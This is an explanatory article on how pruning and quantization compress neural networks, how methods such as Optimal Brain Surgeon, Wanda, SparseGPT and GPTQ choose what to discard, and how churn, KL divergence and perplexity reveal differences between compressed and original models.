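# What Compressing a Neural Network Discards, and Whether It Makes the Model Rigid and Brittle

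## Model compression and the losses in question

Model compression makes a trained neural network smaller so that it uses less memory, runs faster or fits on cheaper hardware. Engineers mostly do this by deleting some of the network's weights (pruning) or storing them less precisely (quantization). Average test scores often barely change, but the compressed network computes something slightly different from the original. The open questions are what compression discards and whether the compressed network behaves worse in ways that average scores don't show.

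### Weights, training loss and perplexity

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a prompt, into an output through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies every incoming number by its own weight, also called a parameter, adds up the products and passes the total through a simple fixed function to the next layer. Large language models have billions or even trillions of weights, which store whatever the model learned in training, from French grammar to the boiling point of ethanol. A given fact is usually spread over a great many weights, so nobody can simply look up which ones hold it, and it is hard to predict what the model will lose when some are deleted.

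In training, the network makes a prediction, and an algorithm scores the error and slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that would have made the error smaller. The score is called the training loss. A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and its loss on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Compression also causes losses in the ordinary sense, where a network can no longer do something it could do before, such as recall a fact, and this can happen while its average prediction loss hardly changes.

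Researchers usually report the prediction loss on a test text as perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(\text{token}_i \mid \text{earlier tokens})\right)$$

If a model gives every correct next token a probability of one quarter, its average loss is ln 4, or about 1.39, and its perplexity is 4. That perplexity matches the uncertainty of a choice among four equally likely options. Lower values are better for both loss and perplexity.

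The original model is the trained network before compression. Researchers also call it the dense model when comparing it with a pruned model, or the full-precision model when comparing it with a quantized one.

### Pruning

Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero. A zero weight adds nothing to a unit's total, which removes the connection. Sparsity is the fraction of weights that are zero, so a network of 8 billion weights at 50% sparsity has 4 billion nonzero weights.

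Pruning methods differ in what they remove. Unstructured pruning removes individual weights anywhere in the network. Semi-structured pruning sets weights to zero in a fixed pattern, most often two in every block of four, because some graphics chips can skip zeros arranged that way. Structured pruning removes whole units, layers or attention heads (the parts of a language model that carry information from one position in the text to another). It gives the most direct gain in speed because what remains is an ordinary, smaller network. According to *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026), a comparison of seven compression techniques on more than 40 datasets, structured pruning also does the most damage when done in a single step, which is why unstructured and semi-structured pruning have become more widespread.

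Pruning methods also differ in timing. One-shot pruning removes weights once, after training. Gradual pruning removes a small share of the weights, retrains the network so that the remaining weights can partly compensate, and repeats. Retraining a large language model takes a lot of compute, so one-shot methods are common for these models. Many of them first run a small sample of data, called the calibration text, through the model to find which weights matter. Quantization methods often use calibration text as well.

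"Sparse" can also describe a model that keeps all its weights but uses only some of them at a time. In its 2026 announcement of a third generation of models, Apple describes a "sparse" model of 20 billion weights that uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time, depending on the request. Apple calls the underlying technique Instruction-Following Pruning, but unlike pruned weights, the idle weights stay in the device's flash storage and can be used for the next prompt.

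### Quantization

Developers commonly store each weight of a language model in 16 bits, which allows 65,536 different patterns, while four bits allow only 16. Quantization therefore rounds each weight to the nearest of a small set of values spread across the weights' range.

Take a row of three weights: 0.9, −0.31 and 0.05. A signed 4-bit number can be any integer from −8 to 7. If the largest weight is to sit at 7, the step between grid points is 0.9/7, or about 0.129. Dividing each weight by the step gives 7, −2.41 and 0.39, and rounding gives 7, −2 and 0. Multiplying back, the weights are now 0.9, −0.257 and 0. The third weight has vanished. Any weight smaller than half a step (about 0.064 here) suffers the same fate, so rounding can delete a small weight just as pruning does. The same recipe at other precisions gives:

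| Treatment | Step | First weight | Second weight | Third weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.9 | −0.31 | 0.05 |
| 8-bit grid | 0.007 | 0.9 | −0.312 | 0.050 |
| 4-bit grid | 0.129 | 0.9 | −0.257 | 0 |
| 2-bit grid | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Pruning the smallest weight | – | 0.9 | −0.31 | 0 |

How much this matters depends on the input. Suppose all three inputs are 1. The original row adds up to 0.64 and the 4-bit row to 0.643, because the two rounding errors nearly cancel. If the third input changes to −1, the original total falls to 0.54, but the 4-bit total stays at 0.643 because the third input no longer affects it. That is an error of 19%. If inputs of the first kind are common and inputs of the second kind are rare, an average over many inputs will make the compressed row look nearly perfect.

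Practical formats reduce this problem by giving each small block of weights its own step size, so that one large weight does not coarsen the grid for all the others. Some also round the activations, the intermediate numbers that pass between layers while the network runs. As with pruning, engineers can compress the model after training or during it. Post-training quantization rounds a finished model. Quantization-aware training simulates the rounding during training, so the training loss reflects its effects and the weights can adjust to limit the harm. Google's June 2026 announcement, *Gemma 4 QAT models*, describes post-training quantization as already effective at preserving quality, but reports even better quality with quantization-aware training. A result for 4-bit models made with one method therefore need not hold for those made with the other.

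Two other techniques are used alongside these. Distillation trains a smaller "student" network, often one produced by pruning, to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher". Low-rank methods replace a large table of weights with the product of two much thinner tables, which together hold fewer numbers.

### Why developers compress, and who runs the result

Models are compressed mainly to save memory. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight, a model with 27 billion weights needs 54 gigabytes just to hold them. Willison (2025), in *Gemma 3 QAT Models*, repeats Google's figure of 14.1 gigabytes for its Gemma 3 model of that size at 4 bits, slightly more than a quarter as much. Yvinec and Culliton (2025), in Google's own account of the release, also titled *Gemma 3 QAT Models*, point out that the smaller version runs on a consumer graphics card, while the 16-bit version had needed a high-end data-centre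 chip. Compression also makes a language model faster, because the model has to read its weights from memory again for each token it produces, and fewer bytes take less time to read.

Many people run compressed models. Apple used quantization-aware training to compress the models behind its new version of Siri, both on its servers and on its devices. Its previous on-device model, with about 3 billion weights, was already trained this way at 2 bits, according to the company's technical report *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025). Google's June 2026 release cut the smallest Gemma 4 model to 1 gigabyte for phones. To reach that size, the engineers stored some parts of the model at 2 bits and kept what Google calls the core reasoning layers at higher precision, a choice that reflects their judgement of which losses the model can tolerate. In November 2026 Tencent released quantized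 weights of its Hy4 flash model for desktop computers, according to TechNode's *Tencent brings Hy4 flash to desktop computers with quantized model release* (2026).

Developers also compress models that are far too large for small devices. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, which would fill about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits. According to its announcement (Kimi, 2026), Moonshot used 4-bit weights, with quantization-aware training from supervised fine-tuning onward, the stage at which a model learns from example answers. Moonshot recommends running the model on 64 or more accelerator chips. The compressed version of such a model is the product, and outsiders may have no finished 16-bit original to compare it with.

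Figures for the whole field are harder to find. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Among the most-downloaded models, quantized ones accounted for 1.1% of downloads in 2023, 3.8% in 2024 and 12.2% in 2025 (the data end in August). These figures cover every type of model, including image generators and text classifiers, so the share among chat models may well be higher. Downloads are also only a rough guide to use, as Longpre and colleagues acknowledge, because one download can serve a single hobbyist or a company with a million customers.

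People often compress models that others trained. Longpre and colleagues attribute over 22% of recent downloads to three groups that mainly repackage other developers' models in more efficient formats, including quantized ones. According to a Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research, the third-largest source of derivative models on the site by 2026 was Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantized and ready-to-tune builds. A developer's published test scores may therefore come from a different version of the model than the one many people use.

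### Three claims about what compression does

The rest of the subject turns on three claims, each stronger than the one before.

The weakest claim is that compression removes information that matters. This isn't obvious, because trained networks contain a good deal of redundancy, and a weight of 0.05 may have been doing nothing useful. To support the claim, a researcher has to show that the original model could do something that the compressed one cannot. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of this because gains on some questions can offset losses on others. A more direct measure is churn, the share of test items whose correctness changes in either direction; some papers call these changes flips. If a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly both before and after compression, but 50 right answers have become wrong and 50 wrong ones have become right, its churn is 10% even though its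 accuracy is unchanged.

The second claim is that compression makes models brittle. A brittle model keeps its average score but performs much worse on inputs that are rare, noisy or unlike the training data. Early experiments on image classifiers suggested that compression has this effect. However, there is a reasonable argument that compression could improve generalisation, which is performance on data the network did not train on, whether from the same source as the training set or a different one. The argument is that a compressed network has less room to memorise the quirks of its training data.

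The third claim is that compression makes models dogmatic, or rigid. "Dogmatic" is not a technical term in this research, and a paper on quantization is unlikely to use it. In everyday speech it describes a person who pronounces without evidence, stays certain when wrong, falls back on received opinion and will not learn. Each of those habits has a rough counterpart that researchers can measure in a network without supposing that the network believes anything:

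1. Answering when the evidence is insufficient. Some test questions leave out the fact needed to settle them. A passage might mention two people leaving an office and then ask which of them forgot the keys. The right response is to withhold judgement, by choosing "unknown" or declining to answer. A model is more dogmatic in this sense if compression makes it name one of the two people more often.
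2. Confidence that outlasts accuracy. Confidence calibration is how closely a model's stated or computed confidence matches how often it is right. (It has no connection with calibration text, despite the name.) Of the answers to which a well-calibrated model assigns 80% confidence, about 80% are correct. If compression pushes that down to 60% while the model goes on assigning 80%, the model has become overconfident.
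3. Errors that drift to common answers. A compressed model will make some new mistakes. They might scatter at random, or they might lean towards whatever was most frequent in training, so that a question about an obscure painter's birthplace gets "Paris".
4. Reduced ability to learn. Given new training data, a compressed network might improve more slowly than its original, or stop improving at a lower level.

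These four can occur separately. For example, a network could become overconfident and still learn new material easily. Rounding could also make a model less confident by flattening the probabilities it assigns to its answers, which would count against the claim in the second sense even if accuracy fell.

All three claims are about how a compressed model differs from its original. Someone choosing a model for a laptop needs a different comparison, because the original may not fit on the machine and the realistic alternative is a smaller, uncompressed model. A large model at 4 bits can be worse than its original on every measure above and still be the best model the laptop can run.

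## How pruning and quantization choose what to discard

The direct way to rank a model's weights for pruning would be to delete one, rerun the model on a test text, restore the weight and move on to the next. For a model with 8 billion weights, this would take 8 billion runs, which is impractical, and it would still miss the effect of removing many weights together. Pruning methods therefore estimate the harm from quantities that take little compute to calculate. Quantization methods have a related problem, because they change every weight slightly and the changes can add up. The standard methods of both kinds come from one formula.

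### Estimating the harm of a change

Write $w$ for the list of all the weights and $L(w)$ for the training loss. Compression adds some change $\delta_i$ to each weight. Pruning weight $i$ means $\delta_i = -w_i$. Rounding it means that $\delta_i$ is the gap between the weight and its grid value, which is at most half a step. If the changes are small, the loss changes by about

$$L(w+\delta)-L(w)\approx g^{\top}\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta=\sum_i g_i\delta_i+\tfrac12\sum_i\sum_j H_{ij}\,\delta_i\delta_j$$

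The gradient, $g$, lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. The Hessian, $H$, is a square table of curvatures. Its diagonal entry $H_{ii}$ measures how sharply the loss curves as weight $i$ changes, and the entry $H_{ij}$ measures how much changing weight $i$ affects the slope for weight $j$. The formula is a Taylor expansion that omits terms of third order and above, so it becomes less reliable as the changes to the weights grow.

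Training ends near a minimum of the loss, where the slopes are close to zero, so the first term nearly vanishes. The remaining term is half the curvature times the square of the distance moved. Deleting a weight of 0.1 whose curvature is 200 raises the loss by ½ × 200 × 0.01, or 1. Deleting a weight of 2 whose curvature is 0.1 raises it by ½ × 0.1 × 4, or 0.2, which is a fifth as much even though the weight is twenty times larger.

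Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, built a pruning method on this idea at the end of the 1980s. Their network read handwritten digits and had 2,578 adjustable weights, so its Hessian already had about 6.5 million entries. To avoid computing them all, they assumed that the harm from deleting several weights is the sum of the separate harms, which leaves only the diagonal. Each weight then gets the score

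$$s_k=\tfrac12 H_{kk}w_k^2$$

The procedure is to train the network, compute the scores, delete some of the lowest-scoring weights, retrain and repeat. Le Cun and colleagues found that the sum of the deleted weights' scores matched the actual increase in loss until about 800 weights, or 30%, had been deleted. After that the loss rose faster than predicted, partly because interactions between weights, which the scores ignore, had become important and partly because the method had begun to delete larger weights. With retraining, the network performed almost as well as the original even after 1,500 weights had been deleted. One-shot pruning of a language model often removes half the weights without retraining.

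The loss is an average over the training examples, so every entry of its Hessian is also an average over them. A weight that is essential for one example in a million but has no effect on the rest therefore has a low average curvature.

### Letting the remaining weights compensate

The simplest score is the weight's magnitude. Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, pointed out that deleting the smallest weights first amounts to assuming that the loss has the same curvature with respect to every weight and that no two weights interact. In every network they examined, the interactions were large. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, uses the full Hessian and adjusts the surviving weights after each deletion.

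The derivation is short. Fix one change, $\delta_q=-w_q$, so that weight $q$ goes to zero, and choose all the other changes to make $\tfrac12\delta^{\top}H\delta$ as small as possible. The solution and its cost are

$$\delta=-\frac{w_q}{[H^{-1}]_{qq}}\,H^{-1}e_q,\qquad \text{cost}_q=\frac{w_q^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{qq}}$$

where $H^{-1}$ is the inverse of the Hessian and $e_q$ is a list with 1 in position $q$ and 0 everywhere else. If the Hessian has only diagonal entries, the cost reduces to the Optimal Brain Damage score and the other weights stay where they are.

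Adjusting the remaining weights to compensate for a deleted one can reduce the average error but increase the error in uncommon cases. Suppose a unit has two inputs, each either +1 or −1, that agree on 95% of tokens, and their weights are 0.5 and 1. Deleting the first weight without changing the second puts the unit's total off by 0.5 on every token, for an average squared error of 0.25. Optimal Brain Surgeon also raises the second weight to 1.45, because the second input usually has the same value as the first. This reduces the average squared error to 0.0475. The total is now off by only 0.05 when the inputs agree, but on the other 5% of tokens the error rises from 0.5 to 0.95.

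Optimal Brain Surgeon did well in its early tests. Hassibi and Stork trained a nine-weight network to compute exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Magnitude pruning and Optimal Brain Damage both removed a weight the network needed, and retraining did not repair the mistake, while Optimal Brain Surgeon removed a weight the network could do without. On three small logic benchmarks, it cut networks of 58, 39 and 39 weights to 14, 15 and 4 without changing their accuracy. These are all toy problems. The exclusive-or network was trained on all four possible inputs, so that test could not show how pruning affects cases missing from the training data.

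### Language models: one layer at a time

The Hessian of an 8-billion-weight model has 64 billion billion entries. Methods for language models therefore set aside the training loss and pursue a more modest goal, which is that each layer taken alone should produce nearly the same output as before:

$$\min_{\widehat W}\;\lVert WX-\widehat WX\rVert^2$$

$W$ is the layer's table of weights and $\widehat W$ its compressed replacement. $X$ holds the layer's inputs when the model runs on the calibration text, with one column per token. The double bars denote the sum of the squared entries of the difference.

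The Taylor formula is exact for this goal because the error is a quadratic function of the weights, with no higher-order terms to neglect. The error is zero at the original weights, so its slope there is zero too. The Hessian for each output is $2XX^{\top}$. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022) noted in *GPTQ* that it depends only on the layer's inputs, so all the layer's outputs share the same Hessian.

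The layer-by-layer goal is convenient, but it uses no correct answers and gives an error the same weight whether later layers depend on the affected output or ignore it. It also relies on a few hundred thousand tokens of calibration text in place of training data that may have run to trillions. *G²PTQ* (2026) tries to recover some of what this goal leaves out by supervising whole blocks of layers and restoring the gradient term to the compensation step. The paper reports a closer match to the original model than earlier methods achieved.

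The layer-output goal leads directly to a popular pruning score. A layer multiplies input $j$ by weight $W_{ij}$ and adds the product to output $i$. Deleting that weight alone changes the output on each token by the weight times the input. Squaring those changes, adding them up over the calibration text and taking the square root gives

$$S_{ij}=\lvert W_{ij}\rvert\cdot\lVert X_j\rVert_2$$

where $\lVert X_j\rVert_2$ is the square root of the summed squares of input $j$. This is the score that Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, call Wanda. The method runs the calibration text through the model, zeroes the lowest-scoring share of the weights feeding each output and moves to the next layer, which now receives the output of the pruned one. It leaves the surviving weights alone. Sun and colleagues showed that the same score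 follows from a more elaborate method, SparseGPT, if one drops the interactions between inputs.

*SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) had kept those interactions. It applies the Optimal Brain Surgeon formulas to each layer, with $XX^{\top}$ as the Hessian. An exact solution would need a separate matrix inversion for every output, so the method processes the weight matrix from left to right and adjusts only the weights further right to compensate for each deletion. It selects the weights to delete one block of 128 columns at a time, so that each selection takes earlier adjustments into account. Pruning a model with 175 billion weights took under four and a half hours on a single GPU.

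Pruning works much better when it takes the inputs into account. On that 175-billion-weight model, Frantar and Alistarh found that magnitude pruning kept accuracy only up to 10% sparsity and collapsed beyond 30%, while SparseGPT reached 60% with little increase in perplexity. Sun and colleagues pruned half the weights of LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model with about 7 billion weights. Its perplexity rose from 5.68 to 17.29 with magnitude pruning, but only to 7.26 with Wanda and 7.22 with SparseGPT. They connect the failure of magnitude pruning to the fact that a few inputs in large language models are about 100 times larger than the rest, so a small weight on one of those inputs can matter more than a large weight elsewhere. At 50% sparsity, the compensating adjustments barely helped. At 70%, adding them to Wanda cut its perplexity from 84.50 to 29.65, though a model at either figure is badly damaged.

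GPTQ has the same goal but rounds weights instead of deleting them. Every weight must move to the grid, so the method chooses where the error goes rather than which weights to change. It rounds one column of weights, calculates the resulting error in the layer's output, and adjusts the weights that are still unrounded to cancel as much of that error as possible. Then it rounds the next column. A weight may therefore end up on a grid point that is not the nearest to its original value. Frantar and colleagues found that the order of rounding makes little difference in large layers.

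| Method | Estimated cost of changing one weight | Curvature it uses | Adjusts the other weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude pruning | $\lvert w\rvert$ | None | No |
| Optimal Brain Damage | $\tfrac12H_{kk}w_k^2$ | Diagonal, training loss | Only by retraining |
| Optimal Brain Surgeon | $w_q^2/(2[H^{-1}]_{qq})$ | Full, training loss | Yes |
| Wanda | $\lvert W_{ij}\rvert\cdot\lVert X_j\rVert_2$ | Diagonal, layer output | No |
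| SparseGPT | $w_m^2/[H^{-1}]_{mm}$ | Full, layer output | Yes |
| GPTQ | (rounding error)$^2/[H^{-1}]_{qq}$ | Full, layer output | Yes |

Newer methods keep the same goal but change the details. *SpenseGPT* (2026), a pruning method, builds on SparseGPT's formulas. *BPDQ* (2026) lets the quantization grid vary but still minimises the layer's output error and takes its Hessian from calibration data.

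### Why rarely used weights score low

According to *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025), Wanda finds the weights that are "both large and frequently used". But some large weights are seldom used. For example, of two hypothetical weights feeding the same output, weight A might be large but used only for a language that barely appears in the calibration text, while weight B makes a tiny correction to everything.

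| | Weight A | Weight B |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 2 | 0.1 |
| Input | 5 on one token in 100,000, otherwise 0 | 1 on every token |
| Error on a token that uses it, if deleted | 10 | 0.1 |
| Average squared error, if deleted | 0.001 | 0.01 |

Deleting A causes an error of 10 on one token in 100,000, so the squared error averages 0.001. Deleting B causes an error of only 0.1, but on every token, so the squared error averages 0.01. Wanda therefore deletes A, even though the error this causes on the rare token is 100 times as large as the error from deleting B. Squaring gives extra weight to large errors, but this one occurs too rarely for that to change the result.

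Sampling makes this worse. In a calibration text of 65,536 tokens (32 passages of 2,048 tokens each), A's input fails to appear in about 52% of random draws. A's score is then zero, however large the weight is. The more usual 128 passages (262,144 tokens) reduce that chance to about 7%, assuming that the rare tokens are scattered evenly. In real text they cluster, because a document on the subject mentions it repeatedly. If the same number of rare tokens came in runs of ten, the larger sample would still miss them 77% of the time.

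However, A would still be removed with a larger sample of the same kind of text, because even with unlimited text the averages would settle at exactly 0.001 and 0.01. A would be kept only if its input appeared on more than one token in 10,000, ten times as often as in the example, and that would require a different mix of text.

Scores that use data produce this pattern. Magnitude pruning would instead delete B and keep A, as would plain 4-bit rounding with no calibration text. If A is the largest weight in its row, the rounding step is 2/7, or about 0.29, so A lands exactly on the grid and B rounds to zero. The average squared error is then ten times as large as it would be from deleting A, but the rare tokens are almost unaffected.

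A numerical safeguard can also change which weight is pruned. GPTQ adds a small constant, 1% of the average diagonal entry, to the diagonal of the Hessian to keep the matrix inversion stable. In the cost formula for pruning, the same constant would have the effect of making every input slightly active all the time. For this pair, it would raise A's cost from 0.001 to 0.021 and leave B's at about 0.01, so B would be pruned instead of A. SparseGPT also includes such a constant, but Wanda does not. Methods with the same goal can therefore differ in how they treat rare uses because of details that have little to do with that goal.

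Scoring cannot be the whole reason that compressed models lose rare knowledge. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, damaged eight language models in seven ways. Four were random, such as adding noise to the weights or zeroing them blindly. The other three were the calibration-guided methods Wanda, SparseGPT and GPTQ. On tasks with short answers, these three removed abilities in nearly the same order as random damage to the same model, with a median correlation of 0.875. Facts with rare answers also tended to fail early under all seven. Random damage uses no scores or calibration text, so rare facts are probably already fragile because of how the original model holds them. Low scores may add to that fragility, but the near-identical order suggests that they are not the main cause, at least for short answers.

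### The limit that information theory sets

A cleverer method might distribute the damage better, but there is a limit to how small the total can be. Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1959 for compressing data, describes that limit. The rate, $R$, is the number of bits spent. The distortion, $D$, is the average error that remains. The rate-distortion function gives the fewest bits that can keep the error at or below $D$:

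$$R(D)=\min_{p(\hat w\mid w)\,:\;\mathbb E[d(w,\hat w)]\le D} I(W;\widehat W)$$

Here $d$ measures the error between an original $w$ and its compressed version $\hat w$, and $p(\hat w\mid w)$ is the rule, possibly random, that turns one into the other. $I(W;\widehat W)$, the mutual information, is the number of bits that the compressed version carries about the original. For a single quantity that follows a bell curve around zero with variance $\sigma^2$, and with squared error as the measure, the answer is

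$$R(D)=\tfrac12\log_2\frac{\sigma^2}{D}\quad\text{if } D<\sigma^2,\qquad\text{otherwise } 0$$

Each extra bit divides the squared error by four. If the permitted error is as large as the variance, it is best to store nothing and replace the value with zero.

With several independent quantities to store, the best way to divide the bits is called reverse water-filling. Set a water level, which is the error allowed in each component. Components with more variance than that get enough bits to bring their error down to the level. Components with less variance get no bits at all. Take variances of 16, 4 and 0.25 and a water level of 1:

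| Variance of the component | Bits assigned | Error that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | ½ log₂(16/1) = 2 | 1 |
| 4 | ½ log₂(4/1) = 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

Allocated this way, the three bits leave a total error of 2.25, whereas giving each component one bit would leave 5.06. The best compressor therefore drops the weakest component completely unless the budget exceeds five bits. A method that optimally minimises average error can thus lose some things completely while preserving others well.

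Gao, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Rate Distortion For Model Compression*, applied this to network weights. The goal is to keep the error in the model's output small, so each weight's error counts in proportion to the average square of its input. They proved a lower limit on the rate for linear regression, a model that multiplies inputs by weights and adds the results, assuming that the weights follow a bell curve and the inputs are uncorrelated. They also proved that a compressor can reach this limit, though not a practical one. In this weighted version, a weight gets no bits if its variance times its average squared input falls below the water level. That product corresponds to the square of Wanda's score, with the variance in place of the squared weight. If 2² and 0.1² stand for the variances of weights A and B, the products are 0.001 and 0.01. At a water level of 0.005, B gets half a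 bit and A gets nothing, and a better algorithm with the same goal would still give A nothing.

For nonlinear networks, Gao and colleagues proved a narrower result. It covers a single unit that outputs the weighted sum of its inputs when that sum is positive and zero otherwise, again with uncorrelated, normally distributed inputs. For this unit, the pruning or quantization that minimises an importance-weighted squared change in the weights also minimises the actual output error. For anything deeper, they rely on a Taylor approximation. In tests on small image classifiers, their objective mostly outperformed one based only on the size of the change in each weight.

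Isik, Weissman and No (2022) concluded in *An Information-Theoretic Justification for Model Pruning* that an optimally compressed model must be sparse, so any good compression method has to prune, explicitly or in effect. They argued that the weights of trained image classifiers fit a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak at zero and longer tails than a bell curve. If the weights are independent and follow this distribution, and the average absolute change in a weight may be at most $D$, the best reconstruction sets a share $\lambda^2D^2$ of the weights to exactly zero, where $1/\lambda$ is the average absolute value of a weight.

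The amount of pruning this justifies depends on the number of bits per weight. The corresponding rate is $-\log_2(\lambda D)$ bits per weight, so the optimal share of zeros is 50% at half a bit, 25% at one bit, and only 0.4% at four bits. The theorem therefore gives strong support for pruning at extreme compression, but very little for deleting half the weights of a model stored at 4 bits.

The two analyses also treat rare inputs differently. Isik and colleagues proved that their measure limits the change in the output for every input up to a given size, however rare. The guarantee is loose because it multiplies together the sizes of all the layers, and it covers plain fully connected networks. Neither set of proofs extends to a language model's attention layers, and both treat the weights as random draws from a known distribution, whereas a developer has one particular model to compress.

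### How far better calibration text helps

If the scores depend on the calibration text, choosing that text well should help. The SparseGPT and Wanda papers describe their methods as fairly insensitive to it, mainly on the evidence of perplexity. Sun and colleagues, for instance, got a perplexity of 7.66 with a single calibration passage, against 7.26 with the usual 128.

Williams and Aletras (2023) tested this more thoroughly in *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning*. They compressed nine models from three families with SparseGPT, Wanda, GPTQ and SpQR, a quantization method that keeps the most sensitive weights at higher precision. For calibration, they drew ten separate random samples of text from each of five sources, including web pages, news articles and Wikipedia. They scored the resulting 1,800 compressed models on 11 tasks.

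The random choice of text sample visibly affected accuracy on individual tasks. When SparseGPT pruned LLaMA-7B ten times, each time with a different sample of the same web text, accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions ranged from 66.4% to 73.0%. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, it ranged from 52.7% to 61.7%, although that test is small and its scores are noisy. Averaged over all the tasks, the ten models differed much less, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, so the choice of sample mostly changed which tasks suffered.

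The source of the text also mattered, but mainly for pruning. The original Vicuna-7B, a chat model built on LLaMA, averaged 64.3%. After SparseGPT, it averaged 52.7% with news articles and 56.3% with RefinedWeb, a filtered collection of web pages. Using RefinedWeb therefore avoided 3.6 of the 11.6 points lost with news articles. Wanda's averages for LLaMA-7B stayed within half a point whatever the source, so changing the text reversed its ranking against SparseGPT. Changing the source usually shifted GPTQ's results by a few tenths of a point and SpQR's by about 0.2.

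Williams and Aletras suspect that pruning is more sensitive because it is more destructive, and the formulas support this. A misjudged deletion sets a weight to zero, whereas plain rounding moves it by at most half a quantization step. The quantized models had also lost little accuracy, so better text could not recover much.

More calibration text of the same kind soon stops helping. When LLaMA-7B was pruned with SparseGPT, its perplexity fell from 55.26 with one passage to 11.12 with 128. Going from 128 passages to 512 raised SparseGPT's average accuracy by only 0.4 points. With Wanda, perplexity fell only from 12.50 with one passage to 11.56 with 128. SparseGPT has to estimate how every pair of inputs varies together, while Wanda needs one number per input, which can be estimated from a short text.

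Perplexity was a poor guide to which calibration text was best. For LLaMA-7B pruned with SparseGPT, calibrating on Wikipedia gave the best perplexity of the five sources, 9.96 against 11.06 with C4, a collection of web pages. But the test text for perplexity also came from Wikipedia, and pruning had kept more of what the model needs for Wikipedia text and less of the rest. On the other tasks, the Wikipedia-calibrated model had the lowest average of the five, 52.0% against 53.9% with C4, and Wikipedia came last for eight of the nine models.

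These models date from 2022 and 2023, and the tests were all in English, so the size of the effects may not carry over to current models. The trade-off should carry over, because the sparsity level fixes how many weights are kept. A developer who needs a compressed model to handle Amharic or tax law can add such text to the calibration data until the weights important for it score above the cut-off. At 50% sparsity, each weight kept this way means that another, less important for the new mix of text, is set to zero.

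## How to tell a compressed model from its original

A compressed model can have nearly the same accuracy as its original while answering many questions differently, because new mistakes can be offset by newly correct answers. Developers usually compare the two models' accuracy on a few standard tests, and may overlook these changes and call the loss negligible in the release notes if the scores differ by less than a point.

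### Why gains and losses nearly cancel

Write $b$ for the share of test items that turn from right to wrong after compression and $c$ for the share that turn from wrong to right. Then

$$\text{net change in accuracy}=c-b,\qquad \text{churn}=b+c$$

Churn is therefore never smaller than the net change.

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) introduced this measure for compressed language models under the name "flips". In its main comparison of six quantization schemes on seven tests, accuracy stayed within 2 points of the original's, while up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Only GPTQ with 8-bit weights left nearly all answers unchanged. More answers flipped on harder tests. One 4-bit method flipped 8–16% of answers on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, but only 3–6% on an easier test of everyday physical reasoning.

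Dutta and colleagues traced the near-balance between losses and gains to the gap between the probabilities of the model's first and second choices. For the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model on MMLU, this gap averaged 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. A small disturbance reverses a narrow lead more easily than a wide one, and 4-bit quantization changed 5.0% of the model's right answers but 13.2% of its wrong ones. This difference helps keep gains close to losses, even though a right answer on a four-option question can change to any of three wrong options, while a wrong answer has only one right option to change to.

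Suppose a model with those rates answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. Compression turns 30 right answers wrong and changes about 53 wrong ones. If a third of the 53 become correct, the model gains 18 right answers and its accuracy falls by 1.2 points. If half become correct, because the right option was often the model's second choice, accuracy falls by about 0.4 points, with churn of 5.6%. These gains can occur without compression improving anything, because close calls can change from wrong to right.

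Churn is also incomplete, because it ignores changes from one wrong answer to another. Counting those changes would have raised the MMLU figures by 43%.

### Comparing probabilities instead of answers

A finer comparison looks at the probabilities behind the answers. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the compressed model's distribution $Q$ over possible next tokens has moved from the original's distribution $P$:

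$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_v p(v)\,\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Researchers average it over many tokens, and because it needs no answer key, they can compute it on any text. Total variation is a simpler alternative: add up the absolute differences between the probabilities and halve the result. Take one question with three options and two compressed versions of the same model:

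| | A | B | C | Top choice | KL divergence | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | A | – | – |
| Version 1 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.10 | B | 0.008 | 0.06 |
| Version 2 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | A | 0.109 | 0.20 |

Only version 2 gives the original's answer, yet its KL divergence is about 14 times that of version 1. If A is correct, churn counts version 1 as changed and version 2 as unchanged, even though version 2 has become much more confident. If C is correct, churn is zero for both. KL divergence measures all of these shifts but does not show whether they are harmful or helpful.

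Perplexity is less sensitive than either, because it uses only the probability of the token that came next, and increases on some tokens cancel decreases on others. A compressed model that gives two successive correct tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125 has the same perplexity as an original that gives each of them 0.25. Dutta and colleagues plotted these differences token by token for four quantization schemes and found that they looked like roughly symmetric noise. Perplexity can also change little while features inside the network disappear or the model becomes less restrained in its answers. In *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) pruned a 7-billion-weight model. Perplexity rose by 3.5% and stereotyped answers by 83.7%.

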